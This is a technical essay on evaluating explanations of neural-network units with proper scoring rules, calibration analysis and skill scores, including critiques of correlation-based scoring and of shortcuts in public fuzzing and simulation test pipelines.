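The narrow explanation has half the Brier penalty of the broad one but a higher CRPS. Its CRPS total is slightly worse than the 184 from forecasting an activation of 0 for every window, because the default distribution gives a 40% chance of a very strong activation to 12 windows where the activation is always weak. Adding the word "weakly" lowers the total by 35 points and makes this explanation the best of the three.

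Under the log score, the two explanations that use the default have the same penalty for strength, so the comparison between them depends only on whether the unit fires. The log score is therefore better for explanations that do not mention strength. The CRPS is better for users who need to predict strength, because in their case a vague explanation should be penalized.

If a unit always fires at the same activation value, the CRPS is the Brier score multiplied by that value, so it has the same weakness on rare events as the Brier score.

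### Emphasizing part of the scale

A user may care about only some activations. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the *threshold-weighted CRPS* in 2011 for this purpose. It multiplies the squared difference at each threshold *x* by a weight *w*(*x*) before adding up:

∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² *w*(*x*) d*x*.

A common choice is a weight of 1 above some value *t* and 0 below it. This is the same as replacing every forecast and real activation below *t* with *t*, then computing the ordinary CRPS. With *t* = 10 in the example above, the totals are 73.6 for the broad explanation, 99.2 for the narrow one and 80.0 for the one with "weakly". The broad explanation now scores best, because only "won't stop" produces strong activations and both narrow explanations leave it out.

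The weights apply to thresholds and not to outcomes, so every window stays in the test and the forecaster's dilemma doesn't arise.

Other weights can reduce the influence of the strongest activations. With *w*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *x*), the range from 0 to 1 counts as much as the range from 9 to 19. This gives the same score as replacing each activation *x* with log(1 + *x*), in both forecasts and outcomes, and then computing the CRPS. This weight seems reasonable for units whose activations have a very long tail, as long as the evaluator measures activations on the same scale throughout.

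### What correlation leaves out

Interpretability researchers rarely use these rules. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, still defines an explanation's faithfulness as the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text.

The correlation uses only the mean of the simulator's distribution and ignores scale and offset. Multiplying every prediction by 10, or adding 3 to all of them, leaves it unchanged. When researchers pool tokens from several passages, the correlation combines differences between passages with differences within them, which can inflate the score of a simulator that only recognizes the right kind of passage.

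A few large activations can also dominate it. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 tokens, a unit is silent on 980, has an activation of 1 on 18, and 20 on the other two. One simulator predicts the two strong activations perfectly and forecasts 0 everywhere else. Another does the same for the 18 weak activations.

| Simulator | Firings found | Correlation | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only the strong activations | 2 of 20 | 0.99 | 18 |
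| Finds only the weak activations | 18 of 20 | 0.14 | 40 |

The first simulator misses 90% of the firings and gets an almost perfect correlation. Absolute error also favors it, but by a much smaller margin.

Whether strong activations should influence the score this much depends partly on their effect on the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the classifier's predictions for each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Strong activations therefore had a disproportionate effect, but most of the total came from weaker ones. Strong activations may account for a larger share of the effect of SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

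With so few influential tokens, a correlation can also change a lot when the test sample changes. According to a reply to the post *statistical takes for mech interp research and beyond*, the Pearson correlation is a meaningful measure of linear association whenever both variances are finite, although people sometimes object that it is invalid for data this skewed. The usual tests and confidence intervals do rely on normally distributed data, so resampling whole passages is a safer way to estimate the uncertainty.

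The correlation is undefined when the simulator makes the same prediction for every token, such as 0. OpenAI's code returns no score in that case, so averaging the remaining scores leaves out some of the least informative explanations. Scoring these explanations as 0 is fairer, since a constant prediction gives no information about when the unit fires.

### Murphy's identity

In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula for how much the correlation leaves out. It starts from the skill score for squared error, which equals R² when the reference forecast is the average activation.

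Let *r* be the correlation, let *s* be the standard deviation of the forecasts, and let *S* be the standard deviation of the real activations. Let *d* be the average forecast minus the average real activation. The mean squared error is

*d*² + *s*² + *S*² − 2*rsS*.

Dividing this by *S*² and subtracting the result from 1 gives

skill = *r*² − (*r* − *s*/*S*)² − (*d*/*S*)².

The first penalty is for forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the second is for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Their names in climpred, a software library for checking climate predictions, are *conditional bias* and *unconditional bias*. Skill is at most *r*² and has no lower limit.

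We can apply the formula to the earlier version of the "stop" feature that always has an activation of 5 when it fires. The three forecasters below predict the stated activation for each of the 100 windows with "stop" and 0 for the other 9,900.

| Forecast for "stop" windows | *r* | *r*² | Penalty for wrong spread | Penalty for wrong average | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0.127 | 0.001 | 0.070 |
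| 1 | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 4.5 | 0.445 | 0.198 | 2.430 | 0.025 | −2.257 |

All three have the same correlation. But the last reader, who is overconfident and believes the feature fires in 90% of the windows with "stop", has more than three times the squared error of someone who always forecasts the average.

The penalty for spread disappears when *s*/*S* equals *r*, so good forecasts should vary less than the activations do, even if this makes simulated activations look less like real ones. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, a standard for seasonal forecasts, forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes and have the right average beat a constant forecast only when the correlation exceeds about 0.5. The standard requires forecasting centers to report the parts of Murphy's formula along with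 the skill score, so that users can see which kind of error they could correct.

In their work on GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues take a score of at least 0.8 to mean that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior. At a score of 0.8, *r*² is 0.64, so the simulation explains at most 64% of the variance on the test passages. If the simulated activations vary as much as the real ones, the skill is 0.60. A neuron with the average score for layer 10, 0.147, has an *r*² of about 2%.

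### Correlation as potential skill

Meteorologists sometimes call *r*² *potential skill*, because it is the skill a forecaster could reach by stretching and shifting the forecasts optimally. In the table above, the overconfident reader could reach a skill of 0.198 by dividing every forecast by 4.5. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) uses a similar decomposition to examine the anomaly correlation, a popular measure for weather models. *Forecast verification*, a guide by the WMO working group JWGFVR, lists association, which correlation measures, as a separate quality from bias, accuracy and skill.

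The best argument for correlation is that an explanation usually contains no information about scale. Multiplying an SAE feature's activations by 10 and dividing its decoder direction by 10 leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, so an activation of 20 is meaningful only relative to what is typical for that feature. OpenAI's simulator uses a scale from 0 to 10, and a comment in the code describes the scale as arbitrary and warns against interpreting its values as activations. Squared error on those values would mostly measure the difference between the simulator's scale and the feature's. Correlation removes that difference without any extra data, so it is a fair way to compare explanations when nobody needs the actual activations.

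Correlation also does better than many alternatives at detecting bad explanations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked 18 measures with two tests, one for missing concept labels and one for extra ones. Only five passed both, including Pearson correlation and F1.

Potential skill can matter more than calibration. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compared two models that forecast how much the price of a stock index future would vary the next day. One used price movements within the day and was better at telling calm days from volatile ones. It failed a standard calibration test that the other model passed, but it had the lower average penalty, 1.78 against 2.52.

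But potential skill is only useful to someone who can make the correction, and a reader without activation data cannot find the right stretch and shift. Computing correlation also fits the line to the same tokens being scored, which inflates scores on small samples. Finally, correlation does not penalize a constant shift. Zero means that an SAE feature is inactive, so a simulator that predicts 3 on every silent token is wrong, and the score should reflect that.

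Correlation can also underrate a simulator, because it allows only straight-line corrections. Suppose a simulator gives levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four tokens with activations of 0, 1, 10 and 100. A curve could convert the levels to the exact activations, but the correlation is 0.82 and *r*² is 0.68. The squared-error decomposition in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also allows nonlinear corrections, because it replaces each forecast with an estimate of the average outcome given that forecast.

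The scale matters again when someone uses the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng had to fit simulated activations to the neuron's scale before putting them into the network for ablation scoring.

### Choosing a score for strength

All of the proper rules need forecasts and outcomes on the same scale. Changing the units affects their scores differently, which matters when averaging scores over many features.

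| Score | What the simulator must provide | Needs a common scale | Effect of multiplying forecasts and activations by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | A probability for each level | Yes, the same levels | None, if the levels are redefined to match |
| CRPS | A full distribution | Yes | 10 times larger |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | A full distribution | Yes, and weights on that scale | 10 times larger, if the weights move too |
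| Log score with a lump at zero | A chance of firing and a density | Yes | 2.3 nats more for each firing |
| Squared error | The mean | Yes | 100 times larger |
| Correlation | One number | No | None |

For simulators that assign a probability to each activation level, the RPS is the easiest score to start with. It works with the output of OpenAI's 2023 method, and its first term scores the forecast of whether the unit reaches level 1. The CRPS is better when the user needs raw activations and the conversion from levels is reliable.

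Researchers still need the correlation to compare their results with earlier work, but it is much more informative when reported with the two penalties in Murphy's formula. These require only the averages and standard deviations of the forecasts and the activations. The correlation is a good guide to the skill a user will get when the penalties are small. When they are large, the explanation may still be good, but the simulated activations need rescaling before being used as forecasts.

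## Checking and repairing calibration

The reader who forecasts 90% for every window with "stop" has four times the Brier penalty of the reader who forecasts 20%. Both divide the windows into the same two groups, so the whole difference comes from calibration. An evaluator can measure how much of a penalty comes from miscalibration and often remove that part by adjusting the forecasts, but then has to decide whether to credit the explanation for the improvement.

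### Reliability diagrams for rare events

A *reliability diagram* plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on or near the diagonal. If a simulator gives only a few distinct forecasts, the evaluator can plot one point for each. Most simulators give many distinct forecasts, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot the observed frequency in each.

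Equal-width bins work badly for rare units because nearly every forecast falls in the lowest bin. Suppose a simulator forecasts 0.1% for 9,000 windows and 1% for 900, which implies nine firings in each group. If 18 windows fire, the point for the 0–10% bin is on the diagonal, even if all 18 came from the 0.1% group. Some people plot each bin at its midpoint, which is 5% for this bin and makes the same forecasts look 27 times too high. The upper bins have too few windows for a precise estimate. With three windows between 80% and 90%, for example, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

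The choice of bins matters for common events too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, over 92 days. One method's diagram changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts were also unstable, typically because many identical forecasts fell on the boundary between two bins. Simulators would often cause this problem because they may give thousands of windows the same tiny probability.

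Their solution is *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. A simple algorithm fits the curve:

1. Sort the windows by forecast and compute the observed frequency for each distinct forecast.
2. Wherever a frequency is higher than the next one up, merge the two groups and compute their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

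In this hypothetical example, the middle two groups are out of order, so the algorithm merges them:

| Forecast | Windows | Firings | Observed frequency | Isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.75% |
| 5% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 1.75% |
| 40% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% |

The data determine the bins, so two evaluators with the same data get the same diagram. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the isotonic curve was closer to the true frequencies than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size. A flat stretch, such as the one from 1% to 5%, suggests that the simulator's distinctions within that range were not informative. It can also appear where the true frequency falls as the forecast rises. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), isotonic regression gives poor corrections in that case.

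For a rare unit, both axes should be logarithmic, because 0.04% and 1.75% are hard to tell apart on linear axes. The diagram should also show how many windows received each forecast.

### How much error could be chance

The number of firings matters more than the number of windows. With ten firings in a group, a 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about half to 1.8 times the observed value. Collecting ten firings to check a forecast of 0.01% would take about 100,000 windows. If a unit never fires in 9,900 windows, its true frequency there could still be as high as 0.03%.

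A *consistency band* shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. The evaluator simulates outcomes from the forecast probabilities, refits the isotonic curve, repeats this many times, and marks the range that contains, say, 90% of the curves at each forecast. If the 1% forecasts in the table were calibrated, their 600 windows would contain between 2 and 10 firings about 94% of the time, so the 12 observed firings suggest that 1% is too low. A *confidence band* instead surrounds the fitted curve and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the data.

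Both bands assume the cases are independent. Windows from the same document often aren't, which makes the bands too narrow. For example, a song that repeats "don't stop" can supply a dozen firings. Taking one window per document avoids this but requires many more documents.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about how to compute the bands. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) cites theoretical results that resampling is unreliable for isotonic regression. It derives confidence bands with guaranteed coverage at any sample size, provided the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. These bands are narrower near 0% and 100%, which helps with rare units, but they need at least 5,000 cases to be informative. For a unit that fires in 0.2% of windows, 5,000 windows contain about ten firings, which may still be too few.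 The resampled bands had roughly the right coverage in the 2021 simulations, so they seem good enough for a first look.

With a very large sample, a standard test of perfect calibration will reject almost any forecaster. It is more useful to know how large the calibration error could be, and a confidence band shows this directly. In the 2022 work, a standard test rejected a model of low birth weight even though the confidence band contained the whole diagonal.

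### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate the calibration error from the rest of the Brier score. Suppose a group of windows all received the forecast *q*ₖ, and the unit fired in a share *o*ₖ of them. By the same algebra that showed why honest forecasts do best, the group's average penalty is

(*q*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

Now average over all windows, so that larger groups count for more. The average of *o*ₖ is the base rate *b*, so the second term averages to *b* minus the average of *o*ₖ². The average of (*o*ₖ − *b*)² is the average of *o*ₖ² minus *b*². Combining these gives

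Brier score = average of (*q*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − average of (*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The three terms are the calibration error, the resolution and the *uncertainty*, which depends only on the base rate. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* shows how to read the first two from a reliability diagram. The calibration error is the average squared distance from the curve to the diagonal, and the resolution is the average squared distance from the curve to a horizontal line at the base rate.

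The overconfident reader gave 90% to 100 of the 10,000 windows, and the unit fired in 20% of those. The other 9,900 received 0%, and the unit never fired in them. The terms are:

- Calibration error: 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.0049
- Resolution: 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.002)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0.002)² = 0.000396
- Uncertainty: 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.001996

The Brier score is therefore 0.0049 − 0.000396 + 0.001996 = 0.0065. *Recalibration*, here changing every 90% forecast to 20%, removes the first term and lowers the score to 0.0016. A forecaster beats the base rate only when its resolution is larger than its calibration error, and here the calibration error is 12 times as large.

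Murphy's formula is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are identical. The version that Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend avoids this by using the isotonic curve. Replacing each forecast with its value on the curve gives a corrected penalty. The calibration error is the original penalty minus the corrected one, and the resolution is the base rate's penalty minus the corrected one. Neither can be negative, and the method works with any proper scoring rule. Under the log score, the overconfident reader's total of 186.3 nats equals 136.3 (the base rate's penalty) − 94.3 (resolution) + 144.3 (calibration error).

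The split can change which forecaster looks best. In the preprint of that work, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey. The raw forecasts from a leading European weather model came last, with a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored. But calibration error accounted for 0.066 of the model's score. Without it, the model would have scored 0.200, the second best of the four.

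### Calibration of activation strength

When a simulator forecasts a full distribution of activations, the evaluator can check it with the *probability integral transform* (PIT). This is *F*(*y*), the forecast probability of an activation no higher than the real one. If the forecast distributions are right, the real activation falls in each tenth of its distribution 10% of the time, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat. According to *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025), a U shape means the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope usually means the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

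Exact zeros distort this histogram. If a reader gives a window an 80% chance of an activation of 0, the PIT is exactly 0.8 whenever the unit stays silent, and it can never be lower. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall over northern tropical Africa* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2017) handles the same problem on dry days by replacing the PIT with a random number between 0 and the forecast probability of no rain.

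Forecasts of levels from 0 to 10 need this adjustment at every level. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives the version for whole numbers, which draws a random value between the forecast probability of a level below the observed one and the forecast probability of the observed level or lower.

The 100 windows with "stop" show how the adjusted histogram works. The cautious reader gives each an 80% chance of silence. The 80 silent windows get values spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and if the strength forecasts are right, the 20 firing windows fill the range from 0.8 to 1. Each tenth of the histogram therefore contains about ten windows. The overconfident reader gives each window only a 10% chance of silence, so all 80 silent windows fall in the lowest tenth and the 20 firing windows spread over the other nine.

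Adding the other 9,900 windows nearly hides this error. Both readers are certain that the unit will be silent there, so the adjustment spreads those windows evenly, 990 to each tenth. The overconfident reader's histogram now has about 1,070 windows in the lowest tenth and 992 in each of the others, which looks almost flat. The evaluator should therefore draw a separate histogram for the windows with high forecasts.

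The evaluator must not select these windows by their outcomes, as with the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) states this rule for PIT histograms. If the evaluator used only the firing windows, all of the cautious reader's PIT values would lie between 0.8 and 1. To check forecasts of activation strength on firing windows, the evaluator should compute the PIT from the forecast distribution of activations *given that the unit fires*.

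A flat histogram doesn't mean the forecasts are informative. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that a forecaster who always uses the long-run distribution gets a flat histogram, and so does one who makes ideal use of all current information. For users who need only the average activation, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the isotonic reliability diagram to forecasts of averages.

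### Who is responsible for miscalibration

A forecast of 90% for every "stop" could be too high because the simulator is overconfident in general, or because the explanation "fires on *stop*" is false and the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The evaluator can leave the forecasts uncorrected, fit one correction for the simulator using other units, or fit a separate correction for each unit. This choice affects which errors count against the explanation.

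Suppose the simulator's 90% forecasts come true half the time on other units, so the shared correction changes 90% to 50%. The table compares the broad explanation with a precise one, "fires on *stop* after *don't* or *won't*". The precise explanation's reader forecasts 90% for the 20 matching windows. Both readers forecast 0% for the other windows, and the corrections leave those forecasts unchanged. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.0020.

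| Correction | Brier score, broad | Brier score, precise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0065 | 0.00002 |
| One per simulator, fitted on other units | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| One per unit | 0.0016 | 0 |

Without correction, all of the simulator's errors count against the explanation. This is the right score for someone who will use the simulator's probabilities as they are. It is less suitable for judging the explanation, because a simulator less prone to extreme forecasts might give a very different result.

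The shared correction removes the simulator's average overconfidence but leaves errors specific to an individual explanation. The broad explanation still scores worse than always forecasting the base rate, because its 90% forecasts come true even less often than the simulator's 90% forecasts usually do. The precise explanation loses some of its advantage because the simulator now forecasts only 50% where the unit always fires.

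A correction fitted on other units may partly reflect bad explanations of those units. If the explainer usually writes overly broad descriptions, the shared correction will remove part of the penalty for them. Anyone comparing two explainers should therefore fit a single correction to explanations from both. Fitting the correction on artificial units that follow a known rule is cleaner still, because every explanation is then correct and any errors come from the simulator.

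The per-unit correction gives the broad explanation the score it would get if it were worded "fires on about one in five uses of *stop*", but that rate comes from the activation data and appears nowhere in the explanation. The correction reduces the penalty from more than three times the base rate's to 20% below it. Someone who saw only the corrected score would not know that the explanation's literal claim is wrong four times out of five.

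Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that recalibration can reduce only the calibration error. It can't recover information that the forecaster lost by giving different cases the same probability. In their example, an event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. Someone who always forecasts 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score 0.16 higher than someone who forecasts 90% for the first half and 10% for the second. In the "stop" example, this loss of information accounts for the entire remaining penalty of 0.0016, because a reader who noticed "don't" and "won't" could forecast every window perfectly.

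Correcting a forecast's calibration may not make it better than a simple baseline. Vogel and colleagues tested nine weather models over northern tropical Africa and found that their raw rainfall forecasts were poorly calibrated and did worse than forecasts based on past rainfall for the same time of year. Statistical corrections made the models' forecasts calibrated and much more accurate, but they still usually did no better than the forecasts based on past rainfall.

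The shared correction is probably the fairest basis for grading explanations, with the uncorrected score reported beside it. The per-unit correction suits people who have activation data and plan to use the corrected forecasts, as long as they credit the result to both the explanation and the data. The per-unit correction can also help identify faulty explanations. If a simulator's 90% forecasts come true 50% of the time in general but only 20% of the time for one unit, that unit's explanation is probably too broad and needs rewriting.

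A strictly increasing correction to the forecasts does not change a unit's AUC. Isotonic regression can change it, because flat stretches of the fitted curve may give different forecasts the same value.

### OpenAI's calibration step

The calibration step in OpenAI's 2023 method fits a straight line that converts simulated levels into the neuron's own activation scale. It doesn't change the probabilities attached to those levels, so a simulator that is overconfident about whether the neuron fires stays overconfident.

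As Chen points out, a positive slope leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding a constant moves every prediction and their average by the same amount. Multiplying by a positive number scales both the covariance with the real activations and the standard deviation of the predictions, so the number cancels when the correlation divides one by the other. A negative slope would reverse the correlation's sign.

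The step does change squared error, and so R². Curved corrections, such as an isotonic one, generally change the correlation as well.

### Fitting a correction safely

An evaluator who fits and tests an isotonic correction on the same passages will always find perfect calibration, even if the original forecasts were random numbers. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the calibration error on the fitted data is exactly zero. The correction can also make random forecasts look informative. For example, if the unit happens to fire on the window with the highest forecast, the correction gives that window a probability of 100%.

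The solution is to fit the correction on some documents and test it on others. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also suggest cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the data and corrects each part with a curve fitted to the rest. The isotonic version of Murphy's split fits and evaluates its curve on the same data, so it tends to overstate the calibration error and the resolution in small samples. The score of 0.200 for the corrected weather model in Niamey is therefore probably too optimistic.

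A unit that fires only a few times provides too little data to fit a whole curve. It is safer to add one constant to the log odds of every forecast, or to fit a straight line to the log odds, which requires estimating two numbers. With only two or three firings, even these corrections are mostly noise, and the shared correction is a better choice.

Test sets with extra firing windows cause a different error. Suppose an evaluator tests the cautious reader on all 20 firing windows and 20 random silent ones. The silent sample includes an average of only 0.16 windows that contain "stop", so the unit fires in about 99% of the test windows with a 20% forecast. The reader looks badly underconfident, and a correction fitted to this test would change an accurate 20% to 99%. The evaluator should apply the selection weights before fitting the curve, or the base-rate correction afterward if its conditions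 hold.

### How well calibrated language models are

Evaluators should not assume that a language model's forecasts are calibrated, whether they come from token probabilities or from percentages the model writes out. Chen notes that calibration depends on both the model and the answer format. A correction fitted with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

Recent evidence from other tasks shows that calibration errors can be large. The clinical triage model in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* did worse than the answers' base rates, so by Murphy's logic its calibration error must have been larger than its resolution. Its probabilities may still have contained information, but a user who took them at face value would have done worse than one who used the base rates.

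The news forecasts that Turtel and colleagues studied were better. Always forecasting the questions' base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.204, so the language model's resolution exceeded its calibration error by 0.018 before training and by about 0.039 afterward. These differences do not show how much of the gain came from better calibration. Bouchacourt and Brison's task was closer to a simulator's, but they did not check calibration.

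Stated percentages are easier to check for calibration than token probabilities. Chat models tend to use round numbers, so an evaluator may see only about a dozen distinct forecasts, while token probabilities are nearly all different. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the error of the isotonic curve shrinks with the square root of the sample size when there are few distinct forecasts, but only with the cube root when forecasts vary continuously. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many windows for stated percentages and eight times as many for token probabilities.

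## Measuring skill against forecasts that ignore the explanation

For a unit that fires in 0.2% of windows, a Brier score of 0.0016 is less impressive than it looks. Someone who never reads the text and always forecasts the base rate gets 0.0020. A skill score combines the two numbers. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a share of the total gain possible. When a perfect forecast has a penalty of 0, this is

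skill = 1 − (penalty of the forecast ÷ penalty of the reference).

The skill here is 0.20. Skill has no lower limit. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page on weather forecasting, advises using the reference forecast instead when skill is negative. In its example, the reference temperature forecast has an average error of 2 degrees, so a skill of 0.25 means an average error of 1.5 degrees. For scores such as balanced accuracy, where 1 is perfect, the formula becomes (score − reference) ÷ (1 − reference).

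Skill isn't needed to rank explanations of one unit, but it shows whether an explanation improves on a forecast that ignores it. The result depends heavily on which forecast is used as the reference.

### Five references

| Reference | What the forecaster uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the unit fires | The forecasts tell some windows apart |
| Token position | Where each token is in the passage | The forecasts depend on more than position |
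| Average activation per token | The unit's usual activation on each token in other text | The forecasts capture some effect of context |
| Shuffled explanation | The same simulator and text, with another unit's explanation | The simulator uses the content of this explanation |
| Best construction rule | The crops, marks and order of the test items | The way the test was built can't account for the score |

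The table lists forecasters roughly from least informed to hardest to beat, but their scores don't always follow that order. On some test sets, a forecast based on position alone scores better than a good simulator.

The reference forecast must use the base rate of the test set. If the unit fires on half the test windows and the evaluator doesn't weight them, the reference is a constant 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. On such a test, the literal reader who forecasts 100% for every "stop" had a Brier score of 0.004, which is a skill of 0.98, compared with −3 on the whole corpus.

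According to JWGFVR, weather forecasters also use *persistence*, the assumption that conditions will not change, as a reference. For a unit, this would mean predicting that its activation on each token equals its activation on the previous one. Persistence would probably be a strong reference for units that stay active over long stretches, but it needs real activations, which the simulator never receives.

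The per-token average is a more practical test. For the "stop" feature, a lookup table built from other text would forecast 20% for windows with "stop" and 0% for the rest, exactly as the cautious reader of the broad explanation does. Against that table, the broad explanation has no skill:

| Reader | Brier skill over base rate | Brier skill over lookup table | Log skill over base rate | Log skill over lookup table |
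|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, forecasts 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Broad, forecasts 90% | −2.26 | −3.06 | −0.29 | −2.72 |
| Narrow ("after *don't*") | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Precise ("after *don't* or *won't*"), forecasts 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tables like this helped Bills and colleagues find neurons with less trivial behavior, including some that respond to similes. An explanation that only matches its table can still be useful, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens makes the table far too long to read, and building it requires activation data.

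### Shuffled and missing explanations

Shuffling explanations between features changes only the description and keeps the simulator, prompt and text the same. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses this to set a floor, scoring each feature with another feature's description. Paulo and colleagues tested random explanations for the same purpose.

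The gap between the real and the shuffled explanation can overstate what the real one contributes, because a wrong explanation can make forecasts worse than having none. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit of a right explanation and the harm of a wrong one in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Each explanation described a model's whole internal state at one token of a source text. A language model answered two-choice questions about that text from the explanation alone, and the researchers recorded the log probability of the correct answer. Late in training, the right explanation raised this log probability by 0.31 to 0.49 nats compared with no explanation, while an explanation of a similar text with a different answer lowered it by 0.91 to 1.86 nats. Most of the gap therefore came from the harm done by the wrong explanation.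 Random shuffling might do less harm, because the researchers chose wrong explanations that were similar to the right ones.

Leaving the explanation blank has a different problem, because a simulator that has never seen a blank one may behave oddly. Chen tried several controls on the small simulator trained to predict which tokens activate a feature. The simulator kept 12% of its score with a blank explanation and 31% with a shuffled one, while a version trained from the start without explanations reached 83%. Depending on the control, the explanation seems to account for 88%, 69% or 17% of the score. The 17% is the fairest figure, since only the retrained version could learn everything else in the data.

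### How to pass a fuzzing test by counting

Some of that other information comes from the software that builds the test. Chen looked for it in several public scoring pipelines, with rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text.

The largest analysis covers 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages that activate the feature (firing passages) and five that don't (silent passages), each with some tokens marked. In a firing passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A silent passage has no activations, so the software instead marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average count of active tokens in the firing passages, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% cutoff, so silent passages get more marks than firing ones, 3.6 on average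 compared with 1.9.

Counting marks is therefore enough to do well. A rule that predicts "no" when a passage has exactly as many marks as each silent passage, and "yes" otherwise, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that read the explanations reached 0.838, so their skill is 0.68 relative to guessing and −4.2 relative to the counting rule.

The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Chen supplies it with the number of marks in the silent passages, which the software computes from the real activations. Chen also tested a rule that doesn't use this number. It predicts "yes" for any unlabeled passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked unlabeled passage in the run. This rule scored 0.905. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. In 27 runs on the larger Gemma-2-2B, the rule that uses the number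 again scored much higher than the language models, 0.981 to 0.794, but the result for the other rule was inconclusive.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring code. That code reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs Chen checked, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

EleutherAI's current scoring library, delphi, has a similar flaw. In Chen's reconstruction of its default settings, every silent passage has a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, while only 4.3% of firing passages do. A rule that checks only whether that token is marked scores 0.978.

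The remedy is to mark silent passages the same way as firing ones. Chen proves that a rule that uses only the marks can reach a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + *D*). Here *D* is the total variation distance between the marks in firing and silent passages, which is the largest difference in how likely the two are to meet any one condition. If a pattern appears in 90% of silent passages and 10% of firing ones, and no other condition separates them better, *D* is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. If both kinds of passage get their marks from the same distribution, *D* is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing.

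### Peaks in the middle

In simulation tests, a token's position can also help predict its activation. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets to 17 tokens centered on the strongest activation, and 91.3% of the snippets in which the unit fires peak on the ninth token. A forecaster who predicts 1 for the ninth token of every snippet and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.732.

Chen derives a formula for this score. Suppose the unit is silent on every token except the central ones. Let *π* be the share of tokens that are central, and let *κ* be the standard deviation of the central activations divided by their mean. The correlation is

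√[(1 − *π*) / (1 − *π* + *κ*²)].

For 17-token snippets, *π* is 1/17. If 20 of 25 snippets have the same central activation and five have none, *κ*² is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.89. The formula doesn't depend on the explanation or the words. The measured 0.732 is lower because neighboring tokens also activate the features and activation strength varies.

Jev, the commercial decision model that Chen used as a simulator, scored 0.478 on a set of these snippets with the real explanations. That score would seem respectable to a reader unaware of the ninth-token cue. Delphi's default windows avoid that cue, and the same kind of fixed-position forecast scores about zero on them.

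### Within and between passages

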